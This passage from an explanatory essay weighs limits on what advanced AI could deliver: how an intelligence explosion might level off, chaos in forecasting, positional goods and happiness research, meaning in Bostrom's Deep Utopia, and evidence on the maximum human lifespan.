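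If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take nearly four years, but each later one takes a month. After four years the researchers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Growth from then on is still extremely fast, and it would soon run into other limits. Ord thinks some minimum is very likely, because designing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades and training a better model takes months. He expects a plausible explosion to speed up, settle into fast exponential growth and finally level off.

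Ord also lists limits at which an intelligence explosion might level off. A perfect reasoner would still need to do experiments. A mind that needed more energy than the Sun supplies would have to wait for a slow expansion to other stars. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each limit intelligence to well below what physics allows. Progress could even stall earlier because of a flaw in the system that started it. The explosion might therefore end with AI that is far more capable than people but still far from the limits of intelligence, so assuming near-perfect knowledge afterwards may be too optimistic.

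### Why better measurements extend forecasts so little

In a chaotic system, a small error ε in the first measurement grows roughly as ε × e^(λt), where *t* is time and λ measures how fast errors grow. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that anyone can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time gives

t = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

The length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of the precision of the initial measurement. Suppose that errors double every two days. An initial error a thousand times smaller than the tolerable one allows a forecast of 20 days, and each further thousandfold improvement in precision adds only another 20 days. A forecast for a whole year would need an initial error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the tolerable one. If the tolerable error were a metre, even a superintelligence could not make the initial measurement, because it would have to be accurate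 to 10⁻⁵⁵ metres, and a proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across.

People can often avoid the problem by measuring again. In the same system, errors would grow by only about 41% between corrections if someone checked and corrected the state every day. An automatic insulin pump works this way, adjusting the dose every few minutes without predicting the patient's blood sugar next month. Many treatments need no detailed forecast. A vaccine protects people without anyone knowing when they will be exposed to the virus. Chaos matters more when nobody can measure the system often or correct it.

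Genewein and colleagues treat imperfect measurement as one of six kinds of limit on any superintelligence. The others are the laws of physics, the time real processes take, the difficulty of rearranging matter, the number of steps some calculations require, and questions that no program can answer. Even AIXI, a mathematical ideal of intelligence that no computer could run, would have to learn about its surroundings from observations.

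Limits on computation are often milder than they sound. Computer scientists have proved that even simplified versions of protein folding belong to a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method that always works. AlphaFold still predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well, because the proofs concern the hardest cases, which may be rare in nature. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues say they can't easily tell from their list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

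Other intelligent beings can be harder to predict than molecules because they respond to predictions about them. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail next month, customers may withdraw their money today. Rivals also have a reason to be unpredictable. Ord lists such cases alongside chaos, and adds that even an optimal reasoner could lose a game if the other side starts with a large enough advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, even the most intelligent player can't win more than a third of the rounds, on average, against someone who chooses at random.

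## Limits set by other people and by the nature of some goods

Better science and more energy wouldn't remove the limits on some of the things people want. Someone who hopes to lead a company, live on the best street or marry a particular person needs other people to lose, or to agree. The economist Fred Hirsch described such limits in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, and Tim Jackson explains in an essay of the same name that Hirsch considered them even more immediate than physical limits.

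### A hundred people and ten places

A positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it, or a better one, than others have. Suppose a hundred people all want to be among the ten richest in their town, and ten succeed. If everyone's income then rises tenfold, the same ten are still the richest and the other ninety still fail. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book, Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership.

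The competition can also make people worse off. If all hundred work ten extra hours a week to move up, and their earnings all rise by the same proportion, the order stays the same. They have more money, but together they have given up a thousand hours of leisure a week, and most of them still didn't get the places they were competing for. Hirsch saw the same waste in education, where people study longer to get jobs that once required less schooling.

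Hirsch's own idea of a positional good was broader than rank. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant any scarce good whose supply can increase little or not at all, at least without a loss of quality. If a hundred families want ten houses by the sea, the ten that can pay most will get them, even if all hundred want to live there for the sea and none cares about status. If every family is ten times as rich after seventy or eighty years of growth, the bids will be higher, but there will still be houses for only ten families.

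Technology could do much more about scarce beaches than about rank, since no technology can put a hundred people in the top ten. Engineers could build new coastline, and an atom-by-atom copy of a Rembrandt would look exactly like the original. Tyssedal notes that a fixed supply matters little in practice when a good substitute is available. A copy would still disappoint a collector who wanted the canvas Rembrandt touched.

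In a blog post, *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), Timothy B. Lee accepts that some goods have an inherently limited supply but finds Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy. One reason for optimism is that people can create more contests. With ten contests, each with ten top places, a hundred people could all be near the top of something. This helps only if they care about their own contest and don't rank the contests against each other.

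Positional limits also matter much less for health. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, whom Tyssedal discusses, point out that good health helps people compete for jobs. If medicine made everyone healthy, that advantage would disappear, but everyone would still be free of disease.

### Love and human attention

Love depends on another person's free choice, but it isn't a positional good, because one couple's happiness takes nothing from another's. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel names positional goods and control over others as important exceptions to the idea that advanced technology could give people whatever they want.

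Suppose Anna wants Ben to love her. A machine that rewired Ben's brain might make him devoted to her, but she wants him to choose her. Technology might greatly increase the number of people who are loved, by introducing compatible people, treating depression or giving everyone more free time, but it could not guarantee anyone the love of a particular person.

Some services are also valuable because a human provides them. A patient may want a nurse who knows what it is like to be afraid, and a machine with better technique would not satisfy that wish. Every hour of one-to-one attention that someone receives is an hour that someone else gives, so people can't on average receive more than they give. The economist Roy Harrod made a similar point in 1958 about mansions that need a large staff, which he thought most people could never have. If machines took over other work, people would have more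 hours for each other, so the average amount of attention each person receives could still rise a long way. Demand for human service may fall as machines improve, but nobody knows by how much.

### Whether economic growth makes people happier

If people judge their incomes mainly by comparison with others, economic growth will do less for happiness than an individual pay rise does. The economist Richard Easterlin found a pattern in 1974 that seems to fit. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2025) define it as the finding that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but over the long run countries whose incomes grow faster don't become happier faster. They attribute this mainly to social comparison. When everyone's income rises, so does the standard against which people judge their own.

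*The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), a separate defence of the idea, reports that Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. India also grew rapidly while life satisfaction stagnated. O'Connor accepts that happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, but argues that only trends over at least ten years can test the paradox. Even the largest estimate he cites implies that an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point.

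That estimate is less discouraging for someone who expects AI to make people much richer. An extra 1% a year for a century multiplies income by 2.7. If the relationship held for larger changes, a tenfold rise in income would add about 2.3 points, which is a lot on a scale of roughly ten points. The main reason for doubt is that the estimate is the highest of several, and that Easterlin and O'Connor find no statistically significant relationship between long-run growth and happiness.

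Critics dispute the evidence. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, Stevenson and Wolfers (2013) compared people and countries at different incomes and found no level above which more money stopped being associated with higher wellbeing. O'Connor replies that such comparisons can't show what growth does over time. *Economic development and emotional well-being* examined changes within 33 European countries and found that people's emotional lives tended to improve as GDP rose, though it does not claim that growth caused the improvement.

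Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, question whether a happiness score means the same thing from one decade to the next. Suppose an American rates her life 7 out of 10 in both 1959 and 1999, but says in 1999 that her life forty years earlier was only a 5. She may be judging by a higher standard, so that a 7 now stands for a better life than it did in 1959. Prati and Senik used such answers about the past to correct American scores from 1959 to 2008. The corrected scores rose substantially, roughly in line with GDP under some of their assumptions.

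Easterlin argues that people misremember how they felt because they know they used to be poorer. In that case the woman was just as happy in 1959, and higher expectations have cancelled the benefit of her higher income. Prati and Senik concede that nobody has separated the two explanations, and think both may be partly right. Flat survey results are therefore weak evidence that growth has not improved people's lives.

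### What a tenfold rise in income might do

Researchers have also disagreed about whether happiness stops rising with income above a certain point. Kahneman and Deaton (2010) used more than 450,000 answers to yes-or-no questions about how Americans had felt the day before, and found that happiness stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth, in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale, and found no such threshold.

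Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports that happiness does level off at around $100,000, but only among the least happy 15–20% of people. For most people it keeps rising, and among the happiest 30% it rises faster above $100,000. The yes-or-no questions could not show this rise because most people already gave the happiest possible answers. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the remaining misery at high incomes may come from things like bereavement, heartbreak and depression.

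Average happiness in the phone data rises with the logarithm of income:

W = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

Here *W* is happiness on a 100-point scale and *Y* is income, so *b* is the number of points associated with a tenfold rise in income. The typical person in a household with $250,000 a year scored about five points higher than the typical person in one with $15,000. The higher income is 16.7 times the lower, and the base-10 logarithm of 16.7 is 1.22, so *b* is about 4. Someone who goes from $20,000 to $40,000 gains as much happiness as someone who goes from $200,000 to $400,000, so the same amount of money adds far more to a poor person's happiness than to a rich person's.

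Four points is a small effect. The correlation between income and happiness in these data is only 0.09, and Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache did. Curing chronic pain might therefore do more for how people feel than making them many times richer.

Even these four points may not apply when everyone becomes richer together. Suppose happiness depends both on what people can buy and on how their income compares with the average, *M*:

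W = a + b × log₁₀(Y) + c × log₁₀(Y/M)

In a survey of one country at one time, *M* is the same for everyone who compares themselves with the national average, so the survey measures only the sum *b* + *c*, which is about 4. If all incomes rise tenfold, *Y*/*M* doesn't change, so people gain only *b*, which could be anywhere from zero to about four points.

| Rise in everyone's income | Points gained if only absolute income matters | If each matters equally | If only relative income matters |
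|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Tenfold | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Thousandfold | 12.3 | 6.1 | 0 |

The last row goes well beyond any income in the survey for most people, so it only illustrates the formula.

Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, tried to separate the effects of absolute and relative income with data on 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. If only relative income mattered and people compared themselves with their neighbours, people in rich counties should feel no better on average than people in poor ones. Yu and Chen found that both kinds of income reduced negative emotions, but only relative income increased positive ones. This would make sense if money relieves hardship for everyone but gives pleasure mainly to those who are richer than their neighbours. However, rich and poor counties differ in many other ways, and some people compare themselves with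 relatives in the city or strangers on television.

O'Connor reports Easterlin's view that people compare themselves with others less, and adapt less, when it comes to family and health, and that full employment and social safety nets raise happiness. If Easterlin is right, AI that cured diseases would do more lasting good than AI that only raised incomes.

### What people would lose if nobody needed their effort

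Many people value effort for its own sake, and abundance could remove the practical reasons for it. Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy, in which even private efforts have no practical use. He thinks a culture of leisure could address the first, since people would still have hobbies, friendships, nature and the arts. Deep redundancy is harder to address, because nobody would need to exercise to stay fit or study to learn.

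In *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, a review in Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis writes that Bostrom imagines an AI nanny so good that parents who raised a child themselves would always be doing the child some harm. They could still love the child, but they would no longer know that the child was better off because of them.

How serious the loss is depends on what welfare is. A hedonist would see no loss as long as people still felt good. On a desire theory, people who want to be needed would lose something, but people happy to be idle would not. On an objective list theory that includes achievement, everyone would lose something if achievement requires making a real difference. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce value in the world, and Bostrom accepts that life in a deep utopia would not meet this condition.

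Bostrom answers that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for less meaning. People could also create what he calls artificial purpose by setting themselves challenges, as climbers do today when they walk up Everest instead of taking a helicopter. A friend could supply a reason for the climb by arranging to be sad unless the climber reached the top. People could keep religious rituals or honour a dead grandmother's wishes, which no machine could do on their behalf. Bostrom also suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for a meaningful life, even for someone who produces none of it.

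His reviewers are only partly convinced. Matthew Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so readers can't tell whether a gain in one makes up for a loss of the other. Scott Alexander, reviewing *Deep Utopia* on Astral Codex Ten, finds the arrangement with the sad friend gimmicky. He also doubts that sport would survive, because nobody would need to hold a weightlifting competition if scientists could calculate from a lifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift. Religion might also lose its point if superintelligence established which faith was true or that none was.

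Chess gives some reason to be less worried about sport. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and people still enjoy playing and watching. But Alexander's objection is about a world where someone could calculate who will win a game between two humans, which nobody can do yet. He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the technology is switched off and a climber who falls can die. Davis objects that people who could change themselves so completely wouldn't stay human for long, so the book may be about the problems of beings who will never exist.

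However capable machines become, people can still be useful to each other as long as they want each other's attention. A woman who wants her brother at her wedding wants him in particular, so neither a machine nor another guest could take his place. This is a smaller contribution than a career in medicine might be, but Alexander points out that most people today aren't transforming society either.

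### Schwitzgebel's evolutionary argument

Schwitzgebel doubts that the world would stay solved. Evolution needs only beings that reproduce at different rates and pass on the traits that affect those rates. He argues that the first advanced AI system able to copy itself and give its copies a stable design would start a line of descendants. If they reproduced faster than they died, their numbers would grow exponentially. Several such lines would compete, and even those with no interest in reproducing would have to compete with them for energy and space.

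Exponential growth in population, like exponential growth in energy use, would outrun expansion into space. If a civilisation spread in all directions at nearly the speed of light, the volume of its territory would grow a millionfold between year 100 and year 10,000 of the expansion. Over the same period, a population that doubled every century would grow by a factor of 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Long before the end of that period, a superintelligence that wanted to use a mountain would have to compete for it with thousands of others.

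Schwitzgebel adds that evolution often rewards cooperation, so the competition need not be violent. The competition would solve Bostrom's problem of purpose by bringing back scarcity, which would give people difficult and important things to do. But if the population grew until each member had barely enough, the result could be worse than boredom.

The argument assumes that nobody can limit reproduction. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, but Schwitzgebel thinks this may be temporary, because a single lineage that kept multiplying could eventually outnumber the rest. A government or alliance that controlled most resources early on might be able to enforce a limit. He guesses that futures without this competition would be unstable, but he doesn't show that such a limit must fail. Whether abundance lasts may depend on politics as much as on technology.

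### Whether people could stop wanting what they can't have

The technology Bostrom imagines would let people change their own desires, so the ninety who missed the top places could stop caring about them. Alexander jokes that, in a rich enough future, people without the scarcest status symbols would still have planet-sized palaces and eternal bliss. Removing people's disappointment might be easy, but it wouldn't always make them better off.

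The case for changing a desire is strongest when the desire is only for rank. A man who is miserable because his neighbour has a larger palace would lose nothing by getting rid of his envy, and he would enjoy his own palace more. If all hundred people did the same, they could also stop working the extra ten hours. They might prefer to remove only the pain of losing, since a game is more fun when the players want to win.

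A family that stopped wanting to live by the sea would be giving something up, because the sea is pleasant regardless of who else has a house there. It would be fairer for the hundred families to take turns in the ten houses, which would give each about five weeks a year. Editing the desire would make sense only for those who still felt worse because they wanted more.

Love is harder to judge. Someone who has spent years longing for a person who doesn't love them may be glad to lose the longing, and most people in that position hope to recover. But a person who could never be hurt by losing anyone would probably no longer be attached to anyone. Likewise, people who removed their wish to be useful would feel better, and on a desire theory they might be better off. Someone who thinks achievement is good in itself would say that these people still lacked something and had only stopped noticing.

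Changing what someone wants is most clearly a gain when they only wanted to be ahead of others and would choose the change freely, fully understanding it. If they wanted something good in itself, losing the desire is a sacrifice, though it may be worth making if they could never have had the thing. Their own judgment afterwards is not enough to show that they gained, because a ruler could make poor people content with poverty and they would all report that life was excellent.

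Schwitzgebel adds that people can safely stop caring about status, but if they also stopped caring about land and energy, they could lose both to others who still wanted them.

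## Whether the human lifespan has a physical limit

Ageing is a clearer test than status or love of whether physics or ignorance limits welfare, because a person can stay healthy without anyone else having to lose or agree. The longest-lived person on record, Jeanne Calment of France, died in 1997 at 122. Some demographers and biologists think people can't live much longer than she did. Others think her record has stood because nobody has yet found a treatment that slows ageing. Beliefs about the maximum have changed before. According to *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, the Hebrews of the late Bronze Age put it at 80 years, and the Romans later put it at 100 or 110.

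### What the second law of thermodynamics allows

Many people see ageing as an example of how everything wears out. Nautilus' *Physics Makes Aging Inevitable* (2016) quotes a researcher who says ageing extracts "chaos from order". Heat keeps molecules in constant motion, and some of the collisions and chemical reactions break DNA or make proteins lose their shape.

But the second law doesn't force a living body to become more disordered, because the body, like the Earth, is not an isolated system. It takes in food and oxygen and gives off heat and waste, and its entropy *S* changes at the rate

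dS/dt = P − X

where *P* is the entropy that processes inside the body produce, which is never negative, and *X* is the net amount that leaves. The body can stay equally well ordered for as long as *X* equals *P*. A person gives off about 120 watts of heat at a body temperature of 310 kelvin, which carries away about 0.39 joules per kelvin every second. In a day, that is as much entropy as 27 kilograms of ice would gain by melting. Repairing damage takes energy, but the second law doesn't say that the repairs must fall behind.

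Growth and reproduction show that living things can maintain order for a very long time. A child's body builds new organs under the same laws of physics as its parents' declining bodies. Eggs and sperm come from a line of cells that has continued unbroken for billions of years. Bownds (2018) quotes the biologist Günter Wagner, who attributes the decline of individual cells to the second law of thermodynamics but adds that a population of single-celled organisms can last indefinitely, because natural selection removes the failing cells. Physics therefore makes damage inevitable but not its accumulation, so the claim that human bodies must age needs a further argument from biology.

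### How the risk of death rises with age

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that the risk of death rises exponentially through adult life. Pyrkov, Avchaciov and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal analysis of blood markers reveals progressive loss of resilience*, give the rate of increase as 0.085 a year, which means that the risk doubles about every eight years. The yearly risk at age *x* is then

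h(x) = h(30) × 2^((x − 30)/8)

Suppose a 30-year-old's risk of dying within a year is 1 in 2,000, which is roughly right for a safe, rich country. The risk rises to 1 in 1,000 at 38, 1 in 63 at 70 and about 1 in 4 at 102.

If the risk instead stayed at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance of surviving another *t* years would be e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over all future years gives the expected remaining life:

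∫ e^(−rt) dt = 1/r

If the annual risk of death stayed at 1 in 2,000, a 30-year-old could expect to live another 2,000 years, or another 1,000 years if the risk were 1 in 1,000. At the lower risk, about 5% of people would die within a century, mostly from accidents, violence and the few diseases that kill young adults, and half would die within 1,400 years.

The same formula gives the expected age at death if medicine changed the risk in other ways.

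| Yearly risk of death after age 30 | Expected age at death |
|---|---|
| Starts at 1 in 2,000, doubles every 8 years | 83 |
| Half as high at every age, doubles every 8 years | 91 |
| Starts at 1 in 2,000, doubles every 16 years | 121 |
| Starts at 1 in 2,000, doubles every 24 years | 153 |
| Stays at 1 in 2,000 | about 2,030 |

Even halving the risk of death at every age would add only about eight years to life expectancy, because an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years. Slowing the rise in risk with age would have a far larger effect.

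### Whether people have already reached the maximum

Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, used two sets of records to argue that human lifespan has a limit. In survival data from 41 countries and territories, they found that since 1900 the chance of reaching a given old age had improved most for ages around 100, and much less for higher ages. They also studied 534 people from France, Japan, Britain and the United States who had lived to at least 110, and recorded the age of the oldest to die in each year from 1968 to 2006. That age rose by about 0.15 years per year until 1994, then fell by 0.28 years per year, though the fall was not statistically significant. They concluded that the yearly maximum had levelled off at about 115, and put the chance of anyone dying at over 125 in a given year at less than 1 in 10,000.

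Newman and Easteal (2017), in *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, repeated the analysis and attributed the result to errors. The survival tables gave whole numbers of survivors per 100,000 births, and above the age of 90 more than half of these figures had been rounded down to zero. Dong and colleagues appear to have used the rounded figures and treated the zeros as ones. The database of the very old also stopped covering France and the United States after 2003, although those countries had 62% of the verified people over 110 who were alive in 2007. With fewer deaths recorded, the oldest person to die each year would tend to be younger. A separate worldwide list showed a significant fall after 1995, but the fall disappeared when Newman and Easteal left out Calment.

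Newman and Easteal then made their own estimate by extending Gompertz's exponential rise in the risk of death to the age at which death within a year becomes certain. In the example above, that age is 118. In some real populations it has exceeded 125, and it has been rising since about 1956. Newman and Easteal advise caution about this method too, because the risk may stop rising so fast at very high ages. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* found no rapid increase after 105 in any of the populations it covered, which supports that possibility.

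The record could stand for a long time even if there were no maximum. If the yearly risk of death levelled off at one half from the age of 110, no age would be impossible to reach, but only about one in 4,100 people who turned 110 would turn 122. Raising the record by another ten years would take roughly a thousand times as many people aged 110. The lack of a new record since 1997 is therefore weak evidence for a fixed limit. Maarten Rozing, who co-authored another reply to Dong and colleagues, told The Scientist, in *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested*, that theirs was an "extreme claim". The World Economic Forum's *The science behind immortality* (2017) reports that, according to critics, either the data are too sparse to reveal a limit or the plateau is closer to 125. The argument apparently continues, since the newsletter Aging with Strength, in *Human longevity has its limits*,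 describes a recent letter to *Nature* in which three scientists from the same college defended the original finding.

Whoever is right about the statistics, the data come from people whose ageing no treatment had slowed. Dong and colleagues see no scientific reason why treatments could not extend life beyond the limit they propose. Jan Vijg, the senior author, says in Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Maximum Human Lifespan Has Already Been Reached, Einstein Researchers Conclude* (2016) that such treatments are conceivable but would have to overcome the many genetic variants that together determine lifespan. This suggests that developing them would be difficult, but it doesn't establish a physical limit.

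### Why life expectancy is rising more slowly

Life expectancy at birth in rich countries rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death records from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and found that the rise in life expectancy had slowed. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, they expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100 unless someone finds a way to slow ageing considerably.

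Gompertz's law explains much of the slowdown. Vaccines, clean water and sanitation mainly saved children and younger adults, and a child who survives an infection may gain seventy or eighty years. Once most people live into their eighties, curing one disease usually leaves the patient with a high and rising risk from all the others. Olshansky told TIME that raising life expectancy much further would require new ways to alter ageing itself. In *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging*, Flood quotes him calling the barrier "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". He doesn't present his results as evidence of what is possible, though they are good evidence of what present medicine will achieve.

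### The loss of resilience

Pyrkov and colleagues looked for a limit inside the body. They used deaths in an American health survey to build an index that converts a routine blood count into an estimate of a person's risk of dying. Illness, stress or a bad week can push the index away from its usual level, and in a healthy person it then drifts back. A simple equation describes this:

dx/dt = −εx + f(t)

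Here *x* is the distance from the person's usual level, *f* stands for random shocks, and ε is the rate of recovery. The recovery time is 1/ε. As ε approaches zero, the recovery time and the size of the swings grow without limit. Similarly, a ball rolls further and takes longer to settle in a shallower bowl.

They measured ε using blood tests from a Russian laboratory. Their main analysis covered 407 people aged 40 to 90 who were not frail and had each taken 10 to 20 tests within about three years. Recovery took about two weeks at age 40 and more than eight at 90. The recovery rate fell roughly in a straight line with age, and extending the line suggested that it would reach zero between the ages of 120 and 150. Daily step counts from several thousand users of fitness wristbands gave a similar result. Since two different measurements agree, the loss of resilience is probably real. It could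 also explain Gompertz's law, because a steady fall in the barrier that keeps someone healthy would produce an exponential rise in the chance of crossing it.

The figure of 120 to 150 is much less certain than the decline itself, because it depends on extending the line 30 to 60 years past the age of the oldest people in the main analysis. If recovery took two weeks at age 40 and eight weeks at 90, the straight line would end at age 107. If it took three weeks at 40 and six weeks at 90, the line would end at 140.

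The "absolute limit of human lifespan" that Pyrkov and colleagues report applies to people who age as people do now. They expect that curing particular diseases would not raise it much but that slowing ageing could, and they know of no law of nature that would prevent this. Their work therefore identifies the decline in the rate of recovery as what a treatment would have to change.

### Competition between cells

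Nelson and Masel (2017) argue in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging* that every multicellular organism must age, even if natural selection against ageing were perfect.

Cells can fail in two ways. They can lose vigour, which means that they do less work of any kind, or they can stop cooperating, which means that they grow at the body's expense, as cancer cells do. If cells compete to survive and divide, the vigorous ones replace the worn-out ones, but the uncooperative ones also gain ground because they spend nothing on the rest of the body. In an adult that has stopped growing, the average vigour *v* and the average cooperation *c* change in each period by

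Δv = α × cov(v, f)/F − m_v

Δc = α × cov(c, f)/F − m_c

where α is the share of cells that compete, *f* is a cell's competitive strength, *F* is the average strength, and *m* is the average loss from new damage. With no competition, α is zero and both averages fall. With competition, cov(v, f) is positive, which can keep vigour up, but cov(c, f) is negative, so cooperation falls faster than before.

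Nelson and Masel illustrated this with a simulation in which 1 cell in 1,000 lost its vigour in each period and 1 in 100,000 turned cancerous. Without competition, worn-out cells gradually took over. A little competition kept more cells healthy early on but let cancerous cells spread later. In a version with no cancerous changes, competition kept the cell population healthy indefinitely.

This suggests how medicine might escape the trap. The immune system already destroys many cancerous and worn-out cells, but it misses some, and doctors with better tests might be able to find and remove those. Nelson and Masel also say that competition between cells can keep working only if the body has a continuous supply of undamaged cells. Bodies run out of them, but doctors might be able to grow more in a laboratory, check them and transplant them. Nobody can yet replace cells throughout a human body,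 and it would be especially hard in the brain, where the arrangement of the old cells stores a person's memories.

The biologist Mitteldorf objects in *In the press this week* (2017) that mutations in the body's cells contribute little to ageing. He attributes ageing to inflammation, loss of sensitivity to insulin and the shrinking of the thymus, an organ of the immune system. The objection only partly succeeds, because Nelson and Masel's definition of damage includes misfolded proteins and changes in gene regulation as well as mutations. Mitteldorf also thinks changes in gene activity drive ageing as if by a programme. Dong and colleagues call the idea that evolution designed ageing as a programme "all but discredited".

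Even if Nelson and Masel are right, their argument sets no maximum age. They acknowledge that immune defences and other mechanisms might slow ageing "perhaps even to negligible rates", and that their model predicts only that the body will decline. *How and why does aging occur?*, a review from December 2025, likewise holds that evolution can slow the degradation of cells but not stop it completely. A body that declined a thousand times more slowly than ours would be consistent with both accounts.

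### Species that hardly age

Ageing varies widely between species. Mitteldorf (2017), in *The Varieties of Aging in Nature*, describes how the demographer Annette Baudisch compared hundreds of animals and plants. In some, the risk of death rises steeply with age, as it does in people, while in others it stays flat for long periods or falls.

The hydra, a freshwater animal about a centimetre long, is the most striking case. Researchers who kept more than 2,000 of them for up to eight years found no increase in the risk of death with age. Hydras constantly renew their bodies from stem cells. They are made of many cells, so either they avoid the decline that Nelson and Masel describe or it happens too slowly for anyone to have noticed.

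Mammals are a better guide to human possibilities than hydras, which have no brain to preserve. Naked mole-rats can live more than 30 years, about ten times as long as mice of similar size, and a 2018 study of about 3,000 captive mole-rats found that their risk of death did not rise with age. Chemical changes in the eyes of bowhead whales suggest that some have lived more than 200 years. But long-lived animals can still age, and Nelson and Masel cite evidence of decline in wild turtles and of cancer in naked mole-rats.

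These animals show that physics permits animal bodies to last much longer than human bodies do. Evolution gave them their long lives through many genetic differences that act from the embryo onwards. Extending the life of a 60-year-old would mean changing a body that has already developed and accumulated damage.

### Slowing and reversing ageing in mice

Experiments on mice directly test whether ageing can be slowed. In 2009, three American laboratories gave mice rapamycin, a drug used to prevent organ transplant rejection. The mice were 600 days old, roughly equivalent to a person of 60. The age by which 90% had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. A higher dose, started at a younger age, later raised median lifespan by about a quarter. In 2025, researchers in Germany reported lifespan gains of around 30% from rapamycin combined with the cancer drug trametinib. Mutant dwarf mice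 that produce no growth hormone live about 50% longer than normal mice.

Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that the record human lifespan hasn't increased because doctors have not yet used anything in people comparable to the restricted diets, rapamycin and genetic changes that extend the maximum lifespan of animals. The record is therefore little guide to what such treatments could do. This is a sound objection to inferring a limit from demographic data, but it is weaker as evidence that the treatments would work in people. Two long studies of rhesus monkeys had conflicting results on whether restricted diets made them live longer, and a species that already lives for eighty years may gain less from the same change than one that lives for three.

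Partial cell reprogramming is more radical, because it aims to make old cells young again. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Inside a body, fully reprogrammed cells would lose their specialised functions and could form tumours. Researchers therefore switch the genes on only briefly, or use three of the four, in the hope of restoring youthful gene activity without changing the cell's type.

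In 2016 this treatment extended the lives of mice with a disease of premature ageing by about a third. In 2020 another team used three of the genes to restore some vision in old mice and in mice with damaged optic nerves. The company Rejuvenate Bio later treated normal mice aged 124 weeks and reported that their median remaining life increased by 109%. But the control mice lived only about nine more weeks, so the treated mice's total lifespan was about 7% longer. That is still impressive for a treatment given so late in life, but the study was small.

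Human trials of partial reprogramming are only beginning. In January 2026 Life Biosciences announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to test the treatment in people with optic nerve diseases. The trial can show whether the treatment is safe in the eye and perhaps whether it improves sight, but not whether reprogramming extends life.

### From turtles to a lifespan of 150

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that AI could help people live to 150. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another doubling would continue the trend. Drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%. Some turtles live for 200 years, so he concludes that humans are "manifestly not at some theoretical upper limit".

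The turtles are good evidence against a physical limit near 120 years on animal life in general, though a bowhead whale would be a better example because it is a warm-blooded mammal. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can make a human body last as long as a turtle's. The limit may be one of knowledge, as Amodei supposes, but we can't tell from the turtles how much there is to learn. Some of a turtle's protection may depend on traits that people would refuse, such as a cold body and a slow metabolism.

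The rodent results support a smaller gain. Even if a 25–50% increase in lifespan carried over fully to people, an expected age at death of 83 would rise to between 104 and 125. For it to reach about 150, the risk of death after age 30 would have to double every 24 years instead of every eight. People would then be ageing at a third of the present rate, which no drug has come close to achieving in a mammal.

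The historical trend is the weakest of the three reasons, because most of the rise in lifespan came from preventing early deaths. *Extending maximal human lifespan* points out that median lifespan has risen by about 50 years in two centuries while the limit near 120 has not moved. Amodei accepts that the next doubling of lifespan would need different methods, but he thinks human science would probably have found a way to continue the trend.

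He also suggests that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", at which medicine improves fast enough for them to live as long as they want, though he says biology may not allow it. Under Gompertz's law, a person's risk of death doubles every eight years, so medicine would have to halve the risk at every age every eight years just to keep that person's risk constant. Death rates from all causes combined would have to fall by more than 8% a year, about four times as fast as cancer death rates have been falling.

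## What recent AI results in mathematics and medicine show

Nobody knows whether AI could make death rates fall that fast, but AI systems have now done enough research to test some of Amodei's reasoning. Mathematics is a good place to start because it needs no cells, animals or patients. Nearly all the time spent on a proof is spent thinking, whereas drug developers spend years waiting for volunteers and results. If a shortage of intelligence holds discovery back, AI should already have sped up mathematics a great deal.

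### From literature searches to the Riemann hypothesis

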